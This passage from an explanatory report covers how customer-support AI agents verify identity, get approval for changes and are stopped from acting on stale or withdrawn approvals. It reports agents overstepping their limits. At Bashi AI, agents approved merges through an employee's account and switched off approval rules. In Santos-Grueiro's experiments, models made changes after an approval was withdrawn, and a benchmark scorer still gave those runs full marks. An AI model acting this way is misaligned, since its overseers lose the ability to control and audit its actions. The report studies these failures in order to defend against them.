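Once a customer enters a correct code, it also covers other connectors for the next 30 minutes. This saves honest customers from repeated checks, but a code entered for an address change could also allow a more serious change. The operator should therefore require stronger verification for the more serious change.

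Where the code is sent also matters. Dawn P says in *Verifying customer identity with Email OTP workflow step* that a related feature sends it to the address on file. Sher recommends collecting an address first if none is on file. The operator's server still has to compare a newly collected address with the one on the account.

Intercom tells operators to run another check on their own servers when Fin looks up data using a value collected in the chat. A customer might give someone else's account number, or Fin might invent one, a risk Intercom considers low but "not zero". This advice is about reading data, but operators have even more reason to follow it when the connector can change a record.

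Salesforce's Agentforce product applies the intersection rule's ownership limit in a similar way. The company's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* recommends verifying a customer with an emailed one-time password. The system then stores the customer's ID in a variable called `VerifiedCustomerId` and requires it as an input to private actions. In an example for an imaginary resort, Ozil (2025) shows how to force that ID into the booking action, so that the agent can make bookings only for the verified customer.

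Salesforce also offers a weaker check for less sensitive actions, using the customer's email address and a private fact about them. A thief may have both from an earlier data leak. Salesforce warns that verification is different from authentication. As with Fin, the operator must decide what proof each change needs, and add any stronger checks.

### A recovery email for a customer who is locked out

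Delegated authority doesn't work for a subscriber who has forgotten her password, because without a session she isn't a verified customer whose permissions the agent can borrow. Even a service account used only for this task would let the agent change the recovery email of anyone whose name a thief typed. The agent's authority has to come from the subscriber proving her identity through a channel already on file, which is the check missing from Meta's recovery tool.

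The water-testing company could handle the request like this:

1. The subscriber gives her username, and the agent passes it to a recovery service.
2. The recovery service looks up her registered phone and sends a code there. The agent can't choose or change the destination.
3. The correct code opens a limited session that permits only a request for a new recovery email.
4. The service stores the new address as pending. It notifies the old address and every other channel on file, with a link that cancels the request.
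5. After three days, if nobody has cancelled, the service changes the address.

The notice and the waiting period protect against a thief who has got past the code, perhaps by stealing the phone. They give the real owner time to object before she loses the account, but only if she sees a message in time. Sending the notice only to the old address is not enough, since she may have asked for the change because she can no longer open that inbox.

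The service should repeat its checks before the final step, as Fin does with the email address. It also shouldn't rely on any phone number or address that changed recently. Otherwise a thief with brief access to the account could register his own phone, wait a day and use it as the channel on file.

A subscriber who is still logged in has permissions to delegate, but her session is weak proof of identity for a change this serious. Gray warns that someone using a shared computer may see the previous user's chat history until a cookie expires, which by default happens after seven days. An emailed code would be better, though thieves often control the victim's inbox. ServiceNow's *Email One-time passwords (OTP) authentication* describes such codes as unsuitable as the only factor for sensitive operations. The company should also ask for a second factor and keep the notice and waiting period.

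A customer who has lost every channel on file still needs an employee, however convincing the story she tells the agent.

### Do narrow permissions make an agent useless?

Each restriction has a drawback. Willing notes that a second factor lengthens conversations and may lower customer satisfaction. MCP's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation requests as friction. The refusals in AGATE's harmless scenarios show that a rule that doesn't fit the situation can interrupt legitimate work. An agent that sends most customers to an employee also saves the operator little.

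But an agent's usefulness depends mainly on how many tasks it can finish, and it can finish many without one powerful token. The water-testing company can give it twenty narrow tools, each with its own limits. An ownership check also doesn't hinder an honest customer, since she isn't trying to change anyone else's record. In Palumbo and colleagues' experiment, agents usually completed the task even after the monitor refused a call.

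Some tasks that seem to require access to another person's data can be done without it. For example, if a parcel has gone to the wrong house, the agent may need to know whether the subscriber's order was mixed up with a neighbour's. A delivery service can compare the two orders and report to the agent only that the labels were swapped.

The restrictions are harder on people who act for someone else, such as a son who manages his mother's subscription. Under the intersection rule, the agent should refuse him even if he is telling the truth. The company can solve this by letting the mother name him in advance and choose what he may do. The token-exchange standard has a field, `may_act`, that identifies a party allowed to act for another. If she hasn't named him, he will need an employee's help.

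Narrow tools also take time to build, because engineers have to write the limits for each one. That work is hard to justify for a request that arrives twice a year, and nobody can write a tool for a request they haven't foreseen. A broad service account would let the agent attempt these rare or unforeseen requests immediately, but they are also the requests where the company knows least about what a correct change looks like. An employee should handle them until they become common enough to justify building a tool.

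## Who should approve a change, and how reliable are approvals?

Some requests need a decision from outside the conversation, however narrow the agent's tools are. People use the word "approval" for two different acts here. The water-testing subscriber *confirms* the change when she looks at a repaired chart and says it is what she wanted, and she is the best judge of that. Only the company can *authorise* the effects on its systems, its money and its other customers, which it does by letting the repair into production.

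The two are easy to mix up because both may consist of somebody clicking "approve". A case from 2026 shows how.

### The repaired chart at Gumroad

Gumroad is a website where people sell digital products such as courses. According to MindStudio's *Gumroad's AI Agent Fixed a Bug*, a seller reported that three large dashes appeared across the sales chart on his phone. Without any employee handling the ticket, Gumroad's AI support agent reproduced the fault, traced it to the code, wrote a test, opened a pull request and tracked the fix until it reached production. It then told the seller that the fix was live and gave him the company's standard $25 credit for reporting a bug.

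The seller checked the chart again and replied that it was still wrong. The marker was now in the right place, but his screenshot showed a shaded bar where the rest of the chart used counts, which made the figures harder to read. No automated test would have caught this, because the code worked and the problem was the agent's poor design choice.

Sahil Lavingia, Gumroad's founder, then decided how the chart should look, and the agent wrote a second version. This time Gumroad required the seller's approval before the pull request could merge. The seller approved it, and the fix went through the release process again.

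MindStudio sells a platform for building agents and presents the case as a model for others, so it has a reason to tell the story favorably. Nate, in *Gumroad Let a Customer Approve Its Code*, gives a similar account to newsletter subscribers. Both accounts also discuss a company with 52 support issues and a recurring problem with Slack access, so one probably draws on the other. Gumroad's own emails to sellers, collected in Releasebot's *Gumroad Release Notes* (2026), don't mention the repair. They do show that Gumroad has published its code since April 2025, so outsiders could check the story against the pull request, but MindStudio doesn't give the pull request number.

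MindStudio also leaves out the details that matter most for deciding who authorised what. It doesn't say whether an engineer read either version of the code, or whether the seller saw the code, a preview or only a picture. It also doesn't say what would have happened if he had never replied.

The seller's confirmation was useful. He spotted a mistake that the agent and its test had missed, and asking him before the second merge was better than asking him after the first. But he could judge only the chart on his own phone, not whether the new code slowed the page for sellers with more sales or showed one seller's figures to another. Lavingia could make the design decision on the company's behalf, but that didn't establish whether the code was safe to run.

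Requiring one customer's approval also lets him block a change everyone else needs. Other sellers may prefer the shaded bar. The water-testing company could show the subscriber a preview of her chart, ask whether it looks right, and then let an engineer who has read her answer decide whether to merge the change.

Replit, the coding platform whose agent deleted a user's database in 2025, says its employees decide earlier, before an agent drafts a patch. EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* summarises an October 2026 talk by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Agents collect the relevant code and ticket details, and employees decide what to tell the customer and whether the code needs to change. If it does, they can ask another agent to draft a patch. An employee has to look at every such ticket, which is the work Gumroad's agent avoided, but a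 customer's complaint leads to a code change only if someone at Replit decides it should.

### Three kinds of gate

Once an operator has accepted that authorisation is its own job, it has to decide when to exercise it. There are three common arrangements:

- **Approve before.** The change waits until a named person or a written rule allows it.
- **Notify and allow undo.** The change runs at once. The system tells the people it affects, and for a set period they can reverse it.
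- **Escalate on a warning sign.** The change runs unless something about it is unusual, such as a third refund in a month. In that case it goes to an employee.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a way to combine such rules. The system first checks an action against a list of things it must always refuse, then against a list of low-risk actions that can run automatically. Anything on neither list goes to a person. An action that nobody foresaw therefore waits for a decision, whereas a system that relies on warning signs alone would run it, because nobody would have written a warning sign for it.

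Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. For a customer-facing agent, it helps to split damage into the number of people affected, the money involved, and the effect on identity or access. Identity needs its own category because a change to it can look minor by the other measures. A new recovery email, for example, affects one person, moves no money and is easy to reverse in the database. According to MindStudio, the company with the Slack problem kept human approval for anything that touched account access or money.

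The worst factor should decide the gate. Averaging them would let the recovery email through on the strength of its small reach. Applied to the four requests, that gives:

| Request | What the subscriber can confirm | Factor that decides | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New delivery address | The address is complete and correct | Reversible until the kit ships | Notify and allow undo |
| New recovery email | She typed the address she meant | Controls access to the account | Approve before |
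| $40 refund | The amount is what she expects | Money the company may not get back | Escalate on a warning sign |
| Chart repair | The chart reads correctly on her phone | Reaches every subscriber | Approve before |

A notice protects only people who have a reason to object to the change. If a thief redirects a kit, the real subscriber will read the email and cancel the change, provided the kit hasn't left yet. Notice and undo would not help with a wrong refund, because the message goes to the customer who gained the $40. The refund therefore needs warning signs based on other records, including refunds in other conversations, because a false story that worked a thousand times would cost $40,000.

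The recovery service's phone code, notices and waiting period already serve as the approval rule for most recovery email changes, so "approve before" doesn't require an employee to look at every request. A person does have to approve each chart repair, because it can't be a standard change.

### What approvers do when the requests keep coming

Human approval works only if the approvers examine the changes. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from programmers, who have been approving AI agents' actions for longer than support staff have.

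Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that people click without reading, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of the prompts if 93% of the proposed actions were harmless.

In a separate study of how people use agents, published a month earlier, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is sensible for a programmer who has the agent's work on her own screen, but less so for an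 employee supervising thousands of customer conversations.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 products could pause for a person to approve an action. Wang and colleagues consider this one of the stronger protections available, but also the most tiring. A single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts, and they argue that users become "OK-button machines", a problem usually called *approval fatigue*.

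They compare it with web browser security warnings, which they say people click through more than 90% of the time. For that number they cite an interview study of analysts who monitor security alarms, so the number is doubtful. The comparison is still reasonable, since both kinds of message interrupt people who are trying to do something else and are nearly always false alarms.

Most products in the survey serve people who own what the agent is changing, so one click both confirms and authorises a change. With a customer-facing agent, Wang and colleagues' findings about fatigue apply to the operator's employees instead.

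The best measurements of how growing load affects reviewers come from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The firm reached its target after ten months, and by then its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

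Each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. But the share of changes that engineers later reverted and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat.

The flat revert rate is the best argument against worrying about tired reviewers. If the half of the scrutiny that was removed had been catching serious faults, more faults should have reached production. Perhaps much of that scrutiny was unnecessary, or automated reviewers and tests made up for it. Reviewers who approve without commenting may also have read the code carefully. But engineers revert only the faults they notice, and He and colleagues chose a company with unlimited access to AI tools, where they expected AI to do unusually well. The result also concerns code written by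 colleagues, who aren't usually trying to get bad work past the reviewer. It may not apply to refund requests, because some customers do try to get bad requests approved.

Other recent studies also found that reviewers have more to do. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of developers who review AI-written code, 77.8% of 239 respondents said that more pull requests have needed review since such code became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very busy contributors probably account for it. Reviewers also left fewer comments per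 thousand lines on all kinds of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

### An approval that no one may have given

Even a complete record of approvals may not show that a person made the decisions. Manji (2026) examined this in *Who Approved This?* at his own company, Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than a change's author to approve it.

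Excluding merges by automated update bots, all 263 merges into the main version of the product between 3 and 16 October 2026 satisfied the rule. For 71 of these (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. He had made some of these decisions himself and an agent passed them on, but he had left others to the agent. He didn't record which, so nobody can now find out.

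This is one very small company, and Manji had set up the arrangement on purpose. But the same problem would arise wherever an agent can act through an employee's login, and it defeats separation of duties without breaking any written rule. In an earlier period, agents at Bashi also switched off the approval requirement for individual merges, which they could do because Manji's account had administrator rights. Manji recommends recording who had the authority to approve a change separately from which account was used to approve it, and ensuring that agents' credentials can't change the controls meant to limit them.

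At the water-testing company, the support agent should therefore be able to add requests to the approval queue but have no other access to it. Employees should approve refunds from their own logins, with a second factor that no agent has.

### Twenty-five hours of review a day

Suppose the water-testing company grows until its agent receives 10,000 requests a day. The agent passes 5% of them to employees, who spend three minutes on each:

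10,000 × 0.05 × 3 minutes = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours

If an employee can review for six hours in a shift, the company needs four or five reviewers on duty every day of the week to give each request three minutes. If only two come in, they have 86 seconds for each request. The queue will be empty by evening in either case, and the approval log will not show how long each review took.

The company can't tell from the reviewers' approval rate whether they are paying attention. If five of the 500 requests are fraudulent, an employee who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. A better test is to mix in fake requests that should be refused, set up so that approving one changes nothing, and count how many the reviewers refuse. If they refuse 12 out of 20, they are stopping roughly 60% of bad requests of that kind, and the company can decide whether that is worth 25 hours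 a day.

Three minutes is also an assumption. Checking whether a kit really was damaged may take ten minutes, which would push the total above 80 hours.

### Can approvals be made less tiring?

**Sending fewer requests to people** is the most direct remedy. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that approval requests fell by 84% when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. The same cut would reduce the company's 25 hours to four.

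A refund can't be confined to a sandbox, because the money has to leave a real account. The nearest equivalent is a limit that the refund service itself enforces. When the company makes a common type of request a standard change with such limits, those requests no longer enter the approval queue. Employees then review fewer cases, and a larger share of those cases deserve a refusal, which may help keep the employees alert.

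Operators can also reduce approval requests carelessly. Many coding tools offer an "always allow" button, and Wang and colleagues point out that each click expands what the agent may do, while almost nothing later removes those permissions. A support manager who turns off approval requests for refunds during a busy week may forget to turn them back on. Such exceptions should expire on a fixed date.

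A more selective approach is to interrupt people only for actions that look risky. Wang and colleagues report that RTBAS, a research system built this way, stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and made the agent only 2% less useful. None of the 21 products had adopted it. Known attacks in an experiment are easier to stop than real fraud, but the result suggests that operators have a workable option between asking about every action and asking about none.

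**Batching** lets a reviewer make one decision about many similar requests. If a box of faulty kits produces 60 refund requests, an employee can check the batch number once and approve refunds for everyone who received a kit from it, which would take a few minutes instead of three hours. Batching is safe only if the shared fact is enough to decide every request. A thief could add a false claim to the 60, so the refund service should still check that each subscriber received a kit from that batch and hasn't already had a refund. Batching also means that customers who ask early have to wait for later requests to arrive.

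**Showing the exact difference** helps reviewers use their three minutes well. In the survey, some products asked for approval with hardly any information about the action, so users had to guess what they were approving. Others showed a *diff*, the old and new versions side by side. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a new recovery email should see the old address, the new one, the proof of identity the subscriber gave and when she last changed her phone number.

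Those facts should come from the company's records. A summary from the agent could help, but it would rely partly on what the customer said, so a persuasive liar would influence the reviewer as well as the agent. The two engineers who answered Manji's survey said their reviews made a difference when they tested a change against something outside the diff. For the $40 refund, that might be the courier's record of whether the kit arrived.

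Automated reviewers don't get tired, and some are now good enough to use. Anthropic has replaced many of Claude Code's prompts with a model that checks each action before it runs. In Anthropic's published tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With 10,000 customer requests a day, the same false-alarm rate would send 40 good requests to employees and add two hours of work. The miss rate is more worrying, though it comes from a small sample of coding tasks and may be quite different for refunds.

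AutoPermissions, a research tool described by Wang and colleagues, predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether users would approve an action. At that rate, it would make about 75 mistakes in 500 decisions. Because it predicts users' choices, even a perfectly accurate version would reproduce any careless ones.

Wang and colleagues object to giving any model the final decision. Some of the information needed isn't in any message, so even a better model wouldn't have it. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. This second objection is weaker if the checking model sees only the company's records, but then it can't judge anything the customer explained.

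In software, automated review hasn't clearly reduced people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much to review. Its interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI reviewers, so the tools may not be the cause of the workload.

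The safest way to use an automated reviewer is to let it stop a change or send it to an employee, but never approve something the operator's rules would have held back. Its mistakes can then cause delays, but they can't let through a change that the other checks would have caught. Manji notes, however, that GitHub now lets an approval from its Copilot reviewer count towards the number a project requires. For the water-testing company's chart, one model could then write the code and another could approve it, with the subscriber's complaint as the only human contribution.

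### Who answers for the change?

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot offers little support for the idea that clicking to approve a change shifts some of the blame from the operator to the customer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

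Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. This is relevant when an agent asks a subscriber to approve a change. If she agrees because the agent has wrongly told her that a new address won't delay her kit, her approval is based on the company's mistake.

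The case is a limited guide because that tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot gave bad information without changing any record. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is broader. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still use other defences, such as that someone else was partly at fault.

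Neither the ruling nor the statute specifies how much weight a customer's click carries. It could well count as evidence. If the subscriber typed the wrong house number, read it back and confirmed it, the company has a fair argument that the lost kit is her fault. That argument covers only her own loss and only what she could have known. She can't accept a risk on behalf of another subscriber whose chart stops working, because he never agreed to anything. If she clicks to accept a refund she isn't owed, the company still chose to let its software pay it.

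Saying only that "the company" is responsible lets each team assume that another has checked. The log should therefore record the customer's confirmation separately from the company's approval of the rule, and name the person who gave that approval. For the $40 refund, it might record that subscriber 5521 confirmed the amount, and that the payment went out under the third version of the refund rule, which the head of customer operations approved. If a thousand wrong refunds went out under that rule, the head of customer operations would have to explain them.

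## How can an approval be tied to the exact change that runs?

A log that names an approver is useful only if the company's software did what that person approved. Suppose an employee at the water-testing company approves a $40 refund for customer 5521 at 10:00, and the refund service sends the money at 10:20, after a queue clears. Three things can go wrong in between, even if the employee's decision was right at 10:00.

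The details can change after approval. She approved a $40 refund to the card that paid for the kit, but the tool call that reaches the refund service might specify $400 or a different card. A prompt injection could cause this, or the model could copy a number wrongly.

The approval can also lapse. At ten past, the employee learns that a colleague has already sent the subscriber a replacement kit, so she withdraws her approval. A refund service that checks only that she originally approved the refund will pay anyway. It will also pay if she never hears about the replacement and so doesn't withdraw her approval, even though the reason for the refund is gone.

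The company can also pay the refund twice if the payment provider sends the $40 but its reply gets lost, and the agent receives an error and requests the refund again.

### An approval that names the amount and the card

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers how customers approve online payments. Where its full checks apply, the payment provider must show the customer the amount and the recipient, and generate a code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, and the provider may accept the code only once. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named recipients.

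The regulation protects payers, so it doesn't govern a company's decision to issue a refund, but the same design works for refunds. Podala Narasimha proposes this design for agents that manage servers. The system computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the tool's name and all the values in the call, and stores it with the approval. If the agent later changes $40 to $400, the hash of the new call won't match the stored one. The approval also expires, and the approver sees the exact values and a preview of the result before deciding.

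A fingerprint protects only the details that go into it. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (vendors' notices about flaws they have fixed) for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each case, the product exceeded an approval or similar permission. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what ran, and nothing had changed between the approval and the action. One product showed the user a command but hid some of the values that controlled what it did. Another applied an approval for a command in one folder to the same command in a different folder.

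In the other five, the approval still applied after the approved action had changed. For example, a user approved running a script, somebody rewrote the script, and the product ran the new version.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the selection rules admitted only cases of this kind, so the collection can't show how often approvals fail. But it does show that an expiry time or a last-minute check that nobody has withdrawn the approval isn't enough, because neither would have helped in the 12 cases where the approval never covered what ran. In some of those, the approval was precise but the product ran something else, such as a different version of an approved plugin. In others, the approval left out details that mattered. For example, if the water-testing company's approval screen shows "$40 to customer 5521" and the refund tool also accepts a card number, the employee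 hasn't approved which card receives the money.

### Five parts of a complete justification

An exact match is no help if the approver has changed her mind. Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, which puts the final check at the *commit point*, the last moment at which the system can still refuse a change. The service that makes the change must find one complete justification for it, with up to five parts:

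| Part | What must be true | For the $40 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone with authority has approved the change and not withdrawn the approval | The employee's approval still stands |
| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The company hasn't already refunded or replaced the kit |
| Finished dependencies | Any step that had to come first is complete | The subscriber has passed the identity check |
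| Exact binding | The request is the one the approval covers | $40, order 812, original card |
| Eligible path | The route the request took is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task or suspended the agent |

Every change needs the grant and the binding. The operator's policy decides which of the others apply.

The service has to check the justification and make the change in one indivisible step, for instance by locking the record while it does both. Otherwise, an approver can withdraw approval after the check but before the change.

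The scheme also works for standard changes, which employees don't approve individually. For refunds, the grant is the refund rule, and the system derives a permission from it for each refund. If the head of customer operations replaces the third version of the rule with a stricter fourth while a refund is waiting, the refund service should test that refund against the fourth version. One of the 17 advisories describes a failure to apply the newer policy, in which OpenClaw ran a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy.

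### Why the parts must come from the same approval

Santos-Grueiro explains the danger of mixing approvals with a support ticket whose version number rises with every edit:

1. The ticket is at version 7, and an approver gives approval 3 for a change to its status.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. The approver gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8.
4. The approver withdraws approval 4. Approval 3 is still in force.

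A program that checks each part separately will let the change through. It finds a live grant in approval 3 and evidence matching the current ticket in approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, but approval 3 was for an older version of the ticket and approval 4 no longer counts, so no valid approval covers the current version.

In the refund case, version 7 might record a damaged kit and version 8 might add that a replacement is on its way. The approver agreed to the refund at version 7, agreed again at version 8, and then decided against it. A program that mixes up the two approvals would still pay the $40.

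Commit-time authorization prevents this by labelling every piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and rejecting any mix of evidence from different approvals. A stale approval doesn't block a valid one, so the change would have gone ahead under approval 4 if the approver had left it in force. None of the 17 advisories involved mixed evidence, and Santos-Grueiro produced the failure only in constructed cases, so it is worth designing against but is not a known cause of losses.

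### Why an unchanged record is not enough

Many web services already support a simpler safeguard, in which a program can request that a change be made only if the record is still at the version the program read. This stops one person from overwriting another's edit. It doesn't detect a withdrawn approval, because approvals usually sit in a different system and withdrawing one doesn't change the record.

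Santos-Grueiro tested this with separate approval and ticket services. Five models prepared a total of 300 requests, and the ticket stayed at version 7 throughout. Sometimes the approver withdrew before the system's preliminary check, and sometimes just after it. Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs:

| Safeguard | Withdrawn before the preliminary check | Withdrawn after it |
|---|---|---|
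| None | Change made | Change made |
| Ticket must still be at version 7 | Change made | Change made |
| Reread the ticket and the approval, then write | Refused | Change made |
| Single-use reservation | Refused | Refused |

All of them let the change through when the approval was still good.

When separate services store a ticket and its approval, the ticket service can lock its own record but not the approval record. So the approval service issues a reservation, which is a short-lived permission for the exact change, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the write. If the approver withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still go through until the reservation expires.

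Shorter reservations reduce that risk but cause more good changes to fail. In cloud tests with 16 simultaneous requests for different records, 3–5% failed when reservations lasted a tenth of a second, and none failed when they lasted one second. A company that can tolerate a one-second delay in withdrawing a $40 refund therefore loses little by letting reservations last that long.

### What agents do when an approval disappears

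A careful enough agent might notice the withdrawal itself, which would make some of this machinery unnecessary. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. Their instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. In some runs the agent got no signal, in others it got a factual notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. With no enforcement outside the model, the agents completed the task through an unauthorised change this often:

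| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's own filter for cyber-security misuse refused some of the requests.

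The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, so they understood the rule, but they differed in how often they checked for changes. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 of 36 for Sonnet and 13 of 27 for Fable. Without that tool, the agents could still have discovered 14 of the 36 changes by rereading the records, but GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authorisation in 8 of those 14 cases. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice runs happened because it sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could reach it.

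Telling the agent about a withdrawal is therefore easy and worth doing, but some software gives no chance to do so. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then run the approved tool call without rereading anything. In 23 test runs, the facts changed while a call was waiting for approval, and LangChain made all 28 of the resulting unauthorised changes. The model had no turn between the change in the facts and the execution, so a better model would not have helped. With checks added at the tool and the ticket service, the system refused all 28.

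A second experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on two old bugs in the Python library Requests. The agents had to repair the code, test it and publish it to production, which required a release owner's approval. In some runs, the owner revoked the approval after the agent had read it, without telling the agent. When the release service checked only that the code repository was as expected, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 such runs. When it also checked the approval, it let through all 12 releases with a valid approval and none with a revoked one.

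The zero is unsurprising, since a service that checks for an approval will refuse a release without one. The agents' instructions named staging as a fallback with its own approval. After a silent revocation, the agents published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. A refusal therefore need not end the job if the operator has given the agent a permitted alternative. The code passed its tests in every run, including the unauthorised ones, so testing would not have revealed the problem. The two weaker models rarely got as far as publishing anything.

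τ-bench's scoring, which can hide a skipped identity check, can hide a withdrawn approval as well. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench's invented shop (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Without enforcement, the five models made unauthorised changes in 13 runs. The benchmark's own scorer gave full marks to all 13, because the final databases were correct.

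### One approval, one payment

Commit-time authorization doesn't by itself stop a second refund, because an approval can remain valid after the company has used it. The operator has to make each approval single-use or list "no earlier refund" among the premises.

Agents often propose the same action again when they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran agents from three model families through 10,152 trials in which the outcome of a high-risk action was uncertain. The agents proposed the same action again in 39.8% of trials. The rate was 58.0% when the action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, and 46.0% after a timeout. Trying again is reasonable given that uncertainty, so the operator can't treat it as a rare malfunction.

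A single-use token stops an approved action from running twice only if the system won't issue another token for the same approval. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user confirms a $500 transfer once and the transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new token for the same confirmation, and a second $500 leaves the account, even though each token was used only once. The system can prevent this by counting uses per confirmation instead of per token, in a record that survives crashes. Keeping that record took an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action.

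*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a fuller system built on the same idea. An agent proposes an action, and a separate controller checks it against policy. If the action passes, the controller issues a signed grant for that action, target and set of values. The grant relies on a single-use allowance, and any replacement grant relies on the same one. A gateway outside the agent holds the target system's credentials. It compares the request with the grant, marks the allowance as used, checks that the policy is still current, and only then sends the request.

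The allowance is not restored, whatever happens next. If the reply never arrives, the gateway records the outcome as "Unknown" and blocks further attempts, because the change may have run anyway.

In the evaluation, up to 128 simultaneous requests competed for each of 82 allowances. Of the 6,560 attempts, exactly one per allowance succeeded, and the system refused the rest. When 32 identical calls reached the gateway at once, it made one change and refused the other 31. In another test, the target made the change but then returned an error. When the agent tried again under a new request number, the gateway refused. The implementation passed all 58 of its tests, one of which contained 12 attack scenarios.

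These results are good evidence that the bookkeeping is correct under competition, but much weaker evidence about how the system would perform in a working business. Everything ran on one computer, the target was a mock-up, and a script played the compromised agent. He and Yu didn't test what happens when the gateway crashes halfway through.

KedgeFlow and commit-time authorization differ mainly in where the last check happens. KedgeFlow's gateway checks that the authority is current just before it sends the request, and can't recall the request afterwards. Commit-time authorization makes the check part of the change itself. This is stricter, but an outside payment company usually completes the refund, and its database can't check the operator's approvals. For the $40 refund, the operator can make its own refund service the commit point and accept that withdrawing the approval seconds later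 won't stop the refund.

### When nobody knows whether the money went out

The payment company has to help prevent duplicates, because only it knows whether it has paid. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describes one way to do this. The operator labels each request with an *idempotency key*, which identifies one operation. Repeating a request with the same key and details within 24 hours doesn't create a second payment. If the key is the same but the details differ, Stripe returns an error.

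The operator's code, not the agent, should derive the key from the approval. Otherwise, an agent that writes a new request after a timeout might send it with a new key, and Stripe could not recognise the repeat. In the older version of its interface, Stripe may also discard a key after 24 hours, and reusing it then can trigger a new payment. Stripe therefore tells businesses to stop retrying after a day and look up what happened.

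*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) reports 210 trials in Stripe's test mode, including repeated requests, conflicting requests and duplicate deliveries. Every trial ended as predicted. The trials used incoming payments, not refunds, but a refund raises the same question of whether the first request took effect.

Refusing to retry protects the company, but if the first request never reached the payment provider, the approval for the subscriber's refund has been used and she still doesn't have her $40. Tong and colleagues allow one replacement, but only after the provider has confirmed that the first request had no effect and has blocked it from taking effect later. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to complete it, and processed one replacement. At the water-testing company, an employee could do the same by hand for the few refunds whose outcome stays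 unknown.

### What strict matching costs

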